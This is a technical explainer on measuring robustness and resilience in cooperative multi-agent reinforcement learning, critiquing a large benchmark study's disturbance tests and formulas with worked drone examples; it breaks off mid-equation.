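# Robustness and resilience of cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning under real-world uncertainty

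## How cooperative agents are trained, and where disturbances enter

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to maximise one shared reward. An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a drone in a swarm, a traffic signal, or an inverter that helps steady the voltage on a power grid. Each agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions from what it has observed, and the agents' policies together make up the joint policy. Researchers usually train the joint policy in a simulator and judge it by its return without disturbances, where the return is the sum of rewards over an episode.

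Outside the simulator, sensors drift, motors lag, radio links drop and machines break. Robustness is roughly the return a fixed policy still earns during such a disturbance, and resilience is the team's ability to recover afterward. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured both in 82,620 experiments, each evaluating one trained team under one condition.

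### The decision problem

The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Li and colleagues define it with eight parts: the agents, the states, the observations, a function that produces those observations, the actions, the transition probabilities, the reward and a discount factor.

In one of their tasks, two quadrotors must each fly to their own goal point without hitting one another. The set of agents $\mathcal{N}$ is the two drones. The state $s \in \mathcal{S}$ is a complete description of the scene at one moment, which neither drone can access. The observation function $O$ gives each drone a partial view from the set $\mathcal{O}$. In the simulator for this kind of flight from *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Batra, Huang and colleagues, 2021), that view contains the drone's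 position relative to its goal, its velocity, orientation and rate of rotation, and the relative positions and velocities of its neighbours. An action is a thrust setting for each of four motors, and the two drones' actions together form the joint action $\mathbf{a} \in \mathcal{A}$. The transition function $\mathcal{P}$ represents the physics and gives the probability of each next state.

The reward $R$ is a single number for the whole team. Batra and colleagues penalise distance from the goal, collisions, and flying closer to a neighbour than twice the size of a drone's frame. They pay each drone separately, whereas a Dec-POMDP has one shared reward, and the shared form is what makes the problem cooperative. Training looks for the joint policy $\pi$ that maximises

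$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim \rho_0}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0\Big]\Big]$$

that is, the expected sum of rewards $r_t$ from a starting state $s_0$ drawn from the distribution $\rho_0$. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. At 0.99, the default in the Li study, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one.

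Because the state is hidden, a good policy generally needs memory. In *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, Amato (2024) defines a local policy as a map from an agent's whole history of actions and observations to its next action, and warns that policies using only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse. This matters especially with noisy sensors, because a policy without memory cannot average several noisy readings into a better estimate. Li and colleagues nevertheless default to a feed-forward network and make a recurrent one, which has memory, optional.

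### Training with more information than the agents will have

Most of the algorithms in this field keep two kinds of neural network. The actor is the policy itself. The critic estimates how much return will follow from a given situation and joint action, a quantity written $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$, where $\mathbf{h}$ is the joint history. Training shifts the parameters $\psi_i$ of agent $i$'s actor along the gradient

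$$\nabla_{\psi_i} J = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\, \nabla_{\psi_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\big]$$

which makes actions that the critic rates highly more probable. Many versions replace $Q$ with the advantage $A$, the amount by which the joint action beats the policy's average from the same history.

In centralised training with decentralised execution, the critic takes in all the agents' observations and actions, which the designer can read from the simulator, while each actor receives only its own. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) states that the learning algorithm has access to the global state, but each learned policy can depend only on its own agent's history. The critic is not used after training, so no component of the deployed team has an overview, and the basic scheme has no way to alert drone 1 that its position sensor has failed.

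The Li study compares three algorithms of this type, all with a centralised critic. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient). Its actors each output one definite action, and it learns from a buffer of past experience.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) studies MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation). MAPPO's actors output action probabilities, and the method limits how far each update can move them. It maximises $\min(\rho A, \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-c, 1+c)A)$, where $\rho$ is the new probability of an action divided by the old one and $A$ is the action's estimated advantage. Li and colleagues use $c = 0.05$, so the objective gives no further gain for raising a good action's probability more than 5 per cent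 above its old value in each round.

MAPPO applies that limit to each agent as though the other agents' policies were fixed. HAPPO (heterogeneous-agent proximal policy optimisation), from *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), updates the agents one after another in random order, with each agent accounting for the changes made before it. A proof shows that the team never gets worse from one update to the next, though Amato notes that the proof covers the fully observable case. In practice, the accumulated correction for earlier changes quickly becomes noisy for agents late in the order, according to *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026).

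Value factorisation does not use actors. In *QMIX* (2018), its best-known form, each agent has its own value network, and a mixing network combines the individual values into one for the team. The mixing weights are never negative, so the team's value cannot fall when an individual value rises. Each agent can therefore pick its own highest-valued action, and together these actions will be the best joint action under the learned team value. Amato points out that the factorisation should fail where one agent's right choice depends on what another does at the same moment. Li and colleagues left QMIX out of their study because most of their tasks need continuous control, so their results are evidence only about actor-critic methods.

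The algorithms also differ in how they explore, meaning how they try actions that do not yet look best. A MADDPG actor would otherwise choose the same action whenever it received the same observation, so the algorithm adds Gaussian noise to its actions during training. MAPPO and HAPPO add an entropy bonus to the objective, a small reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out. Li and colleagues stress that the added noise typically persists throughout training, while a policy under an entropy bonus can still settle into nearly fixed choices. MADDPG agents therefore train the whole time with partners whose actions are slightly perturbed.

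### Tuning for the simulator

A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate, the network size or the weight of the entropy bonus. Parameter sharing is another, in which all agents use one network and train it on their pooled experience. Sharing speeds up learning, and *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes adding each agent's identity number to its observations so that the agents can still behave differently. But sharing still constrains the joint policy, and according to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is a Sequence Modeling Problem* (2022), this can make the outcome exponentially worse as the number of agents grows.

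Researchers commonly choose hyperparameters for the highest return in the undisturbed simulator. The reasons are practical: return is the quantity that training already maximises, measuring it costs only computing time, and published comparisons rank algorithms by it. The history of MAPPO reinforced the habit. Its paper blamed the neglect of this family of methods partly on tuning practices that carry over badly from single-agent work, then reported results competitive with rival methods on four benchmarks after simple modifications. Three test beds recur in such comparisons:

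- The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) has a team of units, each under its own agent, fight a battle in the video game StarCraft II.
- The multi-agent particle environments (MPE) set small tasks for simple bodies moving on a plane, such as spreading out to cover landmarks.
- Multi-Agent MuJoCo divides the joints of one simulated robot among several agents.

Li and colleagues use these only for side checks. Their 18 main tasks come from robot hands, quadrotor swarms, traffic control and voltage control.

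A disturbance is a departure from the training conditions, and even "undisturbed" training can include noise. Batra and colleagues add noise to the drones' estimates of position, orientation and velocity, and model motor lag and uneven thrust, with noise levels estimated from real quadrotors. They call this noise instrumental in preventing the policy from overfitting to an idealised simulator.

### One time step, and what can go wrong in it

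Each pass through the control loop begins with sensing. Drone 1 should receive its true position relative to its goal, but a drifting sensor or an attacker can shift the reading. In the Li study, an observation disturbance changes the policy's input but not the drone's actual position.

Some teams exchange messages. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026) identifies robustness under realistic communication conditions as a research gap. The reason, according to *Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that the algorithm and environment usually run on one machine, whereas physical agents communicate by radio and can lose contact for long periods. Li and colleagues have no separate category for messages, although agents in their traffic tasks receive them from neighbours.

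Next, the actor picks an action, but a gust, a weak battery or a hijacked controller can keep the motors from delivering the intended thrust. Li and colleagues model this by altering the action after the policy has produced its probabilities, so the agent executes the wrong action even though the policy chose correctly.

The environment's physics then determines the next state, and may differ from the simulator's. The drone may weigh more, or the obstacles may be larger and more numerous. Such a change usually lasts the whole episode and affects every agent at once.

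Finally, the team can change, as when a drone lands with a dead battery or a replacement arrives with a different policy. This alters the set of agents $\mathcal{N}$, which is fixed in the Dec-POMDP. Of the 13 disturbances in the Li study, six act on observations, six on actions and one on the environment, and none removes an agent outright.

### How large and how well aimed

A budget, $\epsilon$, limits each disturbance, because unlimited noise would defeat any policy. For observations, $\epsilon$ bounds the size of the shift, while for actions it is a mixing weight, and the agent acts on $\epsilon\hat{\pi} + (1-\epsilon)\pi$, where $\hat{\pi}$ is the disturbing policy. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the disturbing policy therefore chooses the action in about one step in ten. Because $\epsilon$ measures different things for observations and actions, equal budgets do not make the two tests equally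 severe.

Li and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.1 when they disturb all agents and 0.2 when they disturb one. How these settings compare depends on team size. If the draws are independent, at least one of two drones acts wrongly on 19 per cent of steps in the all-agent case, close to the 20 per cent when only one drone is disturbed. In their largest voltage task, with 38 agents, the all-agent figure rises to 98 per cent. The paper is also inconsistent about single-agent action disturbances. The main text gives 0.2 for all of them, but in the appendix a learned policy takes over the single agent with probability 1, which is a far harsher test.

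Within a budget, the disturbance can be more or less well aimed:

| Kind | On an observation | On an action |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Gaussian noise shifts the sensor values | A random action replaces the intended one |
| Greedy | The shift moves the policy's action probabilities as far as possible from their undisturbed values | The action with the lowest critic value replaces the intended one; without such a critic, the policy's least probable action does |
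| Learned | A second policy, trained to lower the team's return, picks the shift | A second policy with the same aim picks the action |

A greedy disturbance is chosen only for its effect at the current step. The shift that changes a drone's action most may do no harm if the drone is far from its neighbour, while a smaller shift could cause a crash as the two pass. Learned disturbances take later effects into account. Li and colleagues call them "optimal", but this describes the aim. Reinforcement learning may not find the most damaging policy, so the true worst-case return can be lower than the one they measure.

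Summaries of results need the same caution. An average over many disturbed episodes shows typical performance, but a safety engineer would plan for the worst case. For changed environments, Li and colleagues sample 50 rollouts and report the worst. Fifty random draws will miss the most harmful 1 per cent of conditions about three times in five, so performance could fall below the reported figure.

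### Why a team is not one large agent

A single robot with a bad sensor has one problem. In a team the fault spreads, because every policy took shape around partners who behaved in a particular way. From drone 1's side, drone 2 is part of the environment:

$$P_1(s' \mid s, a^1) = \sum_{a^2} \mathcal{P}(s' \mid s, a^1, a^2)\, \pi^2(a^2 \mid o^2)$$

If a change in drone 2's policy $\pi^2$ or observation $o^2$ alters its behaviour, drone 1 faces different dynamics even though the physics is the same. Lowe and colleagues raised this as a difficulty in training, where all the policies keep changing. Their centralised critic addresses this by taking every agent's action as input, but the critic is absent at deployment, when only the local actors remain.

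Suppose drone 2 misreads its position and drifts towards drone 1. Drone 1's sensors correctly report a neighbour in a place where neighbours rarely were during training, so its policy has had little training in how to respond. Drone 1 may swerve away from its own goal, which changes what drone 2 observes at the next step. Batra and colleagues showed how much drones depend on one another by removing all information about neighbours from the policy's input in teams of eight. The drones still got close to their targets but could not avoid collisions.

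Lowe and colleagues also warned that a policy can overfit to the other agents and fail when those agents change their behaviour. To prevent this, they trained several sub-policies per agent and picked one at random each episode, so that no agent could rely on a single version of the others. They made the argument mainly about competitors, but it also applies to teammates, and shared-reward training encourages teammates to fit each other closely.

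## Robustness and resilience: two definitions and how they are measured

Suppose drone 2's position sensor starts working again after ten seconds. The pair flew badly during the fault and must now fly back from wherever it ended up. Robustness describes how well the pair flies during the fault, and resilience describes how well it recovers afterward. A team can be good at one and poor at the other, so a single score for coping with faults would hide the difference. Researchers have not always used the words this way, and "resilience" has had nearly opposite meanings in different fields.

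### From forests to control systems

An early version of the distinction comes from ecology. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, defined stability as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. The faster it returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. He defined resilience as the ability to absorb change and persist with the same relationships between populations.

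His main example was the spruce budworm, an insect that has broken out six times in the forests of eastern Canada since the early 1700s. Each outbreak kills most of the mature balsam fir, so the populations swing widely and the system has low stability. But the outbreaks also stop the fir from crowding out spruce and birch, and young fir grows back afterward. The forest community persists because of these swings, so it is highly resilient in Holling's sense.

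Li and colleagues cite Holling in support of their distinction between robustness and resilience in MARL, but his labels are almost the reverse of theirs. They use resilience to mean recovery after a disturbance, which is close to what Holling called stability. His resilience looks more like robustness, although he cared about whether a system survived, not how well it performed.

Holling also described a domain of attraction, the set of states from which a system returns to its usual condition. Outside that set, the system does not return even when the disturbance ends. A drone can probably recover if a gust pushes it a metre off course, but probably not if the gust flips it over just above the ground.

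The MARL usage is closer to control theory. Li and colleagues cite a 2011 conference paper by Quanyan Zhu and Tamer Başar on robust and resilient control of power systems, as well as the pair's later article on the distinction itself. *Disentangling Resilience from Robustness* (Zhu and Başar, 2024) describes three stages of dealing with a disruption. Before the disruption, the aim is to prevent failure. Once prevention fails and performance drops, a recovery mechanism takes over. Afterward, the aim is to restore performance to an acceptable level and keep it there.

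They illustrate this with a system that is either working ($W$) or failed ($F$). The probability $\phi_{WF}$ is the chance of moving from working to failed, and $\phi_{FW}$ is the chance of moving back. Robust design lowers $\phi_{WF}$, and resilient design raises $\phi_{FW}$. If both probabilities apply at every time step, the long-run share of time in failure is

$$\frac{\phi_{WF}}{\phi_{WF} + \phi_{FW}}$$

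A less robust system can be available more of the time if it recovers faster. For example, a hypothetical system with a 1 per cent chance of failing at each time step, and a 5 per cent chance of recovering once it has failed, spends one sixth of its time in failure. A second system with a 5 per cent chance of failing and a 50 per cent chance of recovering spends only one eleventh of its time in failure.

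Zhu and Başar treat the balance between robustness and resilience as a question of cost. In their example, a designer has a fixed budget for an infrastructure network. The designer should build a minimal network and save the rest of the money for repairs if the expected disruption is catastrophic, but spend most of it on a strong network at the start if the disruption is mild.

Their control law can also take the system's mode as an input, so a separate recovery controller can take over after a failure. They compare resilience to an immune system that learns to fight a virus after infection. The policies in the Li study do not learn during the tests and have no recovery mode. The same fixed network controls the flight during the fault and the return afterward, so the study measures whether an ordinary policy still works from unusual states, which is narrower than resilience in the control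 sense.

### "Resilient" methods that were tested for robustness

Earlier MARL papers often used "resilience" to mean performance during a fault. In *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Phan, Gabor and colleagues (2020) trained a normal and a hostile version of every agent. For each episode, their method replaces a fixed fraction of the agents, picked at random, with their hostile versions. Because the hostile agents stay for the whole episode, the team has no chance to recover, and the return measures robustness in the terms used here.

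A year later, Phan, Belzner and colleagues extended the approach to competing teams of varying size in *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*. They evaluated it by its worst-case performance when agents change arbitrarily, which is again a measure of robustness.

The 2020 paper takes its sense of "resilient" from distributed computing, where a resilient service keeps running while some of its components fail. This use is valid, and it is closer to Holling's meaning than recovery is. But it makes comparisons between papers risky, because a method may be called "resilient" without any evidence about recovery. Readers can check for such evidence by seeing whether the disturbance ends before the episode does.

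### The two formulas

Li and colleagues define both quantities by altering the ordinary objective $J(\pi)$, the expected discounted return of the joint policy $\pi$. For robustness, the episode starts normally and the disturbance acts while it runs:

$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{U}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim \rho_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0\Big]\Big]$$

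Here $u$ is one particular disturbance, such as a shift in a drone's sensor readings, drawn from the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, treated here as a probability distribution over disturbances. The starting state $s_0$ comes from the usual starting distribution $\rho_0$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}$ averages over episodes in which the team follows $\pi$ while $u$ interferes. As before, $r_t$ is the team's reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

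For resilience, the episode starts in a disturbed state and then runs without interference:

$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{U}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s_u \sim \rho_u}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=t_u}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s_u\Big]\Big]$$

Here $s_u$ is the state in which the disturbance left the team, $\rho_u$ is the distribution of such states, and $t_u$ is the time at which the team reaches $s_u$. The inner expectation now contains only $\pi$, because the disturbance is off and can affect the result only through the starting state.

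Apart from the time index, this is the ordinary objective with $\rho_u$ in place of $\rho_0$, so Li and colleagues describe resilience as a practical form of generalisation, meaning good performance in situations that training did not cover. A policy could therefore score well simply because its training episodes started from many different states.

The time index is inconsistent, because the sum starts at $t_u$ but the condition places the disturbed state at time 0. Time probably restarts at the disturbed state, since the experiments begin a new episode there. If it instead continued from the start of the disturbance, every later reward would be multiplied by an extra $\gamma^{t_u}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a disturbance that ends at step 100, a recovery would then score only 37 per cent of what the same recovery would score with $t_u = 0$. The paper also omits a more practical detail,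 which is how long the disturbance acts before recovery begins, although this helps determine how far from normal the team ends up.

$J^{\text{robust}}$ also measures the level of performance rather than the loss. Suppose a fault cuts one policy's return from 100 to 70 and leaves another's unchanged at 60. The first policy ranks as more robust, though it lost 30 points and the second lost none. This ranking is right for an operator who wants the most output during a fault, but a researcher comparing the policies' sensitivity to the fault would also need to look at the drop.

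### Average or worst case

Robust control usually judges a policy by the most harmful disturbance in the set:

$$J^{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \min_{u \in \mathcal{U}}\; \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim \rho_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0\Big]$$

Li and colleagues note that most research on robust reinforcement learning aims to improve worst-case performance, but their own formula averages over $\mathcal{U}$. These two criteria can rank policies differently. For example, if three disturbances are equally likely, a policy that earns 90, 90 and 30 has a higher average than one that earns 68 each time (70 against 68), but its worst result is less than half as good. An operator who meets small faults every day might reasonably prefer the first policy, but someone flying drones over a crowd would prefer the second.

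The experiments mix the two approaches. A learned disturbance approximates the minimum within one disturbance type, while random noise gives something closer to an average. The greedy and learned disturbances are also fitted to the policy under test, so two policies facing nominally the same learned disturbance face different disturbances. This is appropriate for a worst-case test, but it does not match the formula, which uses a single distribution $\mathcal{U}$ for all policies.

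The test of changed environments differs most from the formula because its score is the worst return from 50 rollouts. If each rollout is a single episode and returns are normally distributed, the worst of 50 will by chance fall about 2.25 standard deviations below the mean on average, even if the changes to the environment have no effect. Part of the gap between this score and the undisturbed average therefore comes from using the worst rollout as the score.

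Some of the changes affect the scoring rather than the task. For instance, the test varies the reward for collisions in the quadrotor tasks and the weight on rotation in the robot-hand tasks. A team could therefore behave identically and still get a different return.

### What the study ran

Li and colleagues first trained teams with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO using default hyperparameters. They then trained more teams, changing one of 15 hyperparameters at a time. Finally, they froze every policy and tested it. Because the policies are frozen, a team cannot adapt to a fault through further training, and a learned adversary trains against policies that do not change.

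The 18 tasks come from four environments:

| Environment | What the team controls | Tasks | Steps per episode (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dexterous hands | Two robot hands, each with 24 degrees of freedom | 6 | 80 |
| Quadrotor swarms | Small drones, one agent per drone | 6 | 1,600 |
| Traffic | Signals at road junctions, or a line of cars | 3 | 1,000 |
| Voltage control | 6, 22 or 38 solar-panel inverters | 3 | 200 |

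The robot hands push a block, turn a cup by 90 degrees, reorient two objects, stack two blocks, and pass or throw an object from one hand to the other in two ways. The drones hold a formation, gather at one point with and without obstacles, and fly to random positions among obstacles. They also swap goals mid-flight, and in the last task two groups have to fly through each other at high speed.

In one traffic task, agents control the signals on a five-by-five grid of streets. In another, cars close the gap to a leading vehicle, and in the third, they slow down behind it. In voltage control, each agent adjusts an inverter's reactive power, a component of alternating current that affects voltage, to keep the power grid within safe limits. The largest power grid has 337 loads in 22 regions, and each agent sees only its own region.

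All four environments are simulators, although Li and colleagues call them "real-world environments". The hands and drones are models of actual robots. Li and colleagues point out that policies trained on these models can transfer to hardware, but they report no hardware tests of their own. The voltage tasks use real public data from power grids.

The traffic tasks have the weakest link to reality. The suite included one task based on a real map, the signals at 28 junctions in Monaco, but Li and colleagues left it out because its agents need different observation and action spaces. The remaining signal task uses a synthetic grid, and the two car tasks simulate vehicles following one another. The study still covers a broader set of problems than the usual video-game battles and particle worlds. But because it simulates both the faults and the systems, it does not show whether the results hold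 for physical equipment.

### What 82,620 counts

Three kinds of disturbance (random, greedy and learned) and two scopes (one agent or all agents) make six settings each for observations and actions, and the changed environment is the 13th. Each setting gives one robustness test and one resilience test, and the undisturbed test brings the total to 27. The full count is then

$$5 \text{ seeds} \times 27 \text{ tests} \times 18 \text{ tasks} \times 34 \text{ models} = 82{,}620$$

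A seed sets the random numbers used in training, so using five seeds means repeating the training five times. A "model" here is the training setup with one combination of hyperparameters.

Most of these experiments are repeated tests of the same teams. Each team has 27 scores, so there are only 3,060 trained teams. There were even fewer training runs, because the early-stopped version is a snapshot saved during an ordinary run. The 27 scores for one team are also not independent, since an unlucky seed that makes a team train badly will lower many of them. The result for any one version on any one task comes from only five training runs.

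The figure of 34 is puzzling because the product has no factor for the three algorithms. The paper lists 17 general alternatives to the default settings, plus six specific to MADDPG and five each for MAPPO and HAPPO. HAPPO does not support parameter sharing, so one alternative does not apply to it. Including the default version of each algorithm, this gives 24 versions of MADDPG, 23 of MAPPO and 22 of HAPPO, or 69 in total. One way to reach 34 is to count the default and the general alternatives once across all three algorithms, then add each algorithm's specific alternatives.

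If every algorithm went through every available version, the study would contain 167,670 evaluations of 6,210 teams. It is very large on either count, and reportedly used about 230,000 hours on high-end graphics cards. But the number of evaluations is a poor measure of its statistical strength.

### Putting the returns on one scale

A return of −50 might be excellent in one task and terrible in another, so Li and colleagues normalise the scores before combining tasks. For their correlations they use the z-score,

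$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - \mu_{\text{task}}}{\sigma_{\text{task}}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{task}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{task}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of all returns recorded in that task. The pool includes every algorithm, hyperparameter and disturbance, along with untrained models. Within a task, this keeps the policies in the same order. But a score of 1 means only that a result lies one standard deviation above the average of this particular pool, and adding a single severe attack to the benchmark would shift every existing score.

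To study hyperparameters, they measure progress relative to an untrained team:

$$\text{score} = \frac{R_{\text{new}} - R_0}{R_{\text{def}} - R_0}$$

$R_{\text{new}}$ is the return with the altered hyperparameter, $R_{\text{def}}$ is the return with the default settings and $R_0$ is the return without training. An untrained team scores 0 and a team with the default settings scores 1. A third measure, the percentage change from the default, equals this score minus 1.

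These percentages depend heavily on how much the default team learned. Suppose an untrained team earns −500, the default team earns −100 and a new setting raises the return to −60. The 40-point improvement is 10 per cent of the 400 points the default team gained through training. If the default team had reached only −480, a gain of 20 points, the same improvement would be 200 per cent. Li and colleagues reduce this effect by winsorising the results, which means replacing extreme values with a cut-off value, but a large percentage may still reflect a weak default more than a strong new setting.

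No version of the score takes into account how much return was still available from the state in which a resilience test began.

### A worked example

In this invented example, two drones are hovering at their goals when a sensor fault begins. At each step, the team loses one point per metre of the drones' combined distance from their goals. The fault lasts 10 steps, and the sensors then work normally for 20 steps. Rewards are not discounted.

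Under Policy A, the drones fly cautiously. The combined distance grows by 1 metre per step during the fault, up to 4 metres, and shrinks by 1 metre per step afterward. Policy B reacts more strongly. The distance grows by 2 metres per step, up to 8 metres, then shrinks by 2 metres per step, the fastest the drones can manage.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Return during the fault | −34 | −68 |
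| Return after the fault, starting 4 m away | −6 | −2 |
| Return after the fault, starting 8 m away | −28 | −12 |

Policy A is more robust because it loses half as much during the fault, but Policy B is more resilient because it recovers in half the time from either starting distance and loses less during recovery.

Li and colleagues' procedure would give a different answer because it starts each resilience test from the disturbed state that the tested policy itself reached. Policy A would start 4 metres away and score −6, and Policy B would start 8 metres away and score −12. Policy A now looks more resilient as well, but only because it was already closer when the fault ended, so its advantage in robustness is counted twice. This is easy to miss because $\rho_u$ is written as if it depended only on the disturbance, when it also depends on the policy.

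The starting distance also limits the score a team can get. At full speed, the best possible return is −2 from 4 metres away and −12 from 8 metres away. Policy B therefore recovered perfectly, while Policy A scored 4 points below its best possible return, yet Policy A has the higher score. Comparisons with undisturbed episodes are equally unreliable. If a normal episode began 10 metres from the goals, Policy A would earn −45 with no fault, far below its resilience score of −6. One of the study's quadrotor tasks had this problem, because the drones started their resilience test much closer to the goal than in a normal episode.

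The total also doesn't show how long recovery took. A hypothetical Policy C starts 8 metres away, comes within 2 metres in three steps, hovers 1 metre off for 16 steps and reaches the goals on the 20th. Its return is −28, the same as Policy A's from that distance, but Policy A arrives on the eighth step. If being a metre off is harmless, Policy C might be preferable because it covers most of the distance sooner. For a drone that has to dock precisely, Policy A is clearly better. A measure of recovery over time is needed to distinguish the two.

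The total is even less informative in long episodes. Suppose Policy B recovers in four steps and then hovers with an average error of 0.1 metres. In an episode of 1,600 steps without discounting, it would lose 12 points while recovering and about 160 while hovering, so the resilience score would mostly measure ordinary flying.

### Starting every policy from the same states

A fairer comparison would use one common set of disturbed states. The researcher would run all the policies under each disturbance, save the states they reach and pool them into a set $D$. Every policy would then restart from every state in $D$ with the disturbance off:

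$$J^{\text{common}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{H}\gamma^k r_k \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of saved states, $k$ is the number of steps since the restart, and $H$ is the length of the test. In the example, $D$ contains the states 4 and 8 metres away. Policy A averages −17 and Policy B averages −7, so the ranking now agrees with how well the policies recover.

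Starting both policies from a common set of states removes the advantage of an easier start and makes the best attainable return the same for both. Where that return is known, measuring each policy's shortfall from it makes the comparison even clearer, with Policy A falling short by 10 points on average and Policy B by none. The researcher could also count the states from which each policy recovers, which would roughly indicate its domain of attraction in Holling's sense. Measuring the time to recovery would also require recording performance at every step.

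The average still depends on which states are chosen. If one very poor policy contributes many crashes to the pool, the average will mostly measure recovery from crashes, even if a competent team would almost never reach those states. Saving the same number of states from each policy and reporting results separately for each disturbance would limit this problem.

Starting each policy from its own disturbed state is still useful for measuring the total loss from a fault, including losses during recovery, which may matter to an operator choosing between the two policies. Policy A loses 40 points over the whole event and Policy B loses 80, so Policy A is the better choice for this fault, even though it recovers more slowly. However, this test does not measure recovery separately.

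Restarting also creates a problem for policies with memory. When a real fault ends, a recurrent network's memory still holds traces of the false readings. In Li and colleagues' software, the routine that prepares agents for an episode clears this memory. If the resilience tests use that routine, as starting a new episode suggests, recurrent policies begin recovery without the traces they would have in use. The software's default feed-forward policies have no memory to clear. For recurrent policies, the test could replay the last observations before the fault ended, including the false ones, so that the network begins recovery with the memory the fault would have left.

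## Observation noise and sensor failure

A sensor fault that shifts drone 2's position readings one metre to the right does harm only if it makes the drone's policy choose a different action. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) notes that deliberate attacks on observations also work by changing the agent's action.

### How one false reading spreads

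In this invented example, two drones fly along a line. Drone 2's goal is at 0, and drone 1's goal is 2 metres to the left of that. At each step, drone 2 moves half the distance to its goal, as measured by its sensor. It starts at its goal, but the sensor reads 1 metre too far right, so the drone moves half a metre left. It moves another quarter of a metre at the next step and gradually settles 1 metre left of its goal.

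Drone 1's sensors correctly show that a neighbour is too close, so drone 1 backs away to keep 2 metres of space and ends up 1 metre from its goal. If the team loses one point per metre of error at each step, it now loses two points per step, and half of that loss comes from drone 1, which has no fault.

The policy network determines how much an observation error changes the agent's action. If drone 2 had to choose between "hold" and "climb", a small error would leave the choice unchanged in most states and reverse it only near the point where the policy switches between them. The same noise could therefore have no effect for a hundred steps and then cause a collision.

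### Shared errors and conflicting errors

A team has several sensors, which helps if their errors are independent. Suppose $n$ drones estimate the position of the same target and pool their estimates. If each error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If ten drones each have a typical error of 1 metre, the average of their estimates is typically off by about 0.32 metres when the errors are independent and 0.74 metres when their correlation is 0.5. If all the drones make the same error, averaging does not help. Adding drones reduces only the independent part of the error.

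Shared errors also remove the team's backups. If each of ten drones has a 20 per cent chance of missing a target and their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about once in ten million tries. If the misses instead come from fog that blinds every drone at once, all ten will miss it 20 per cent of the time. A shared calibration error or interference with satellite positioning could have the same effect.

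Some tasks depend more on agreement between agents than on accuracy. In these tasks, conflicting sensor errors do more harm than shared ones, although the reverse is true when the team relies on backups. Two drones can still keep their formation if both their readings shift 1 metre to the right, but they may collide if the readings shift in opposite directions. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) gives an example from StarCraft, where units win by attacking the weakest enemy together. False readings that make each unit pick a different enemy break up the attack.

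Independent noise can also have related effects. Mingqian Li (2026), in *SIGMA*, added separately drawn noise to each unit's observations in two StarCraft battles and ran the network on both the clean and noisy versions. For each unit $i$ and time step $t$, Li measured the relative change in the values the network gave to the unit's possible actions:

$$E_i^t = \frac{\lVert Q^t_{i,\text{noisy}} - Q^t_{i,\text{clean}} \rVert}{\lVert Q^t_{i,\text{clean}} \rVert}$$

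Li's method, SIGMA, groups units with similar observations. In a battle of five marines against six, the average correlation of $E$ over time was 0.31 for units in the same group and 0.08 for units in different groups. With eight marines against nine, the figures were 0.35 and 0.27. When units were assigned at random to groups of the same sizes, the two correlations were almost the same.

So noise tends to disrupt similar units at the same moments. But $E$ measures the size of a change, not its direction, so the units need not make the same mistake. Some of the correlation may come from the formula, because units with similar observations probably have similar action values in the denominator. SIGMA also gives every unit in a group the same summary of the group's observations. If Li measured the correlations on SIGMA's own networks, one unit's noise would reach the rest of its group through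 this summary.

### Three levels of severity

The random, greedy and learned disturbances introduced earlier each measure something different. Gaussian noise, the random kind, resembles an imprecise sensor and measures average performance when errors have no aim. It is a mild test, because random errors in different features mostly cancel out. Suppose one output of a network is a weighted sum of its input features, with weights $w_k$. Noise with standard deviation $\epsilon$ in every feature typically changes the output by

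$$\epsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k w_k^2}$$

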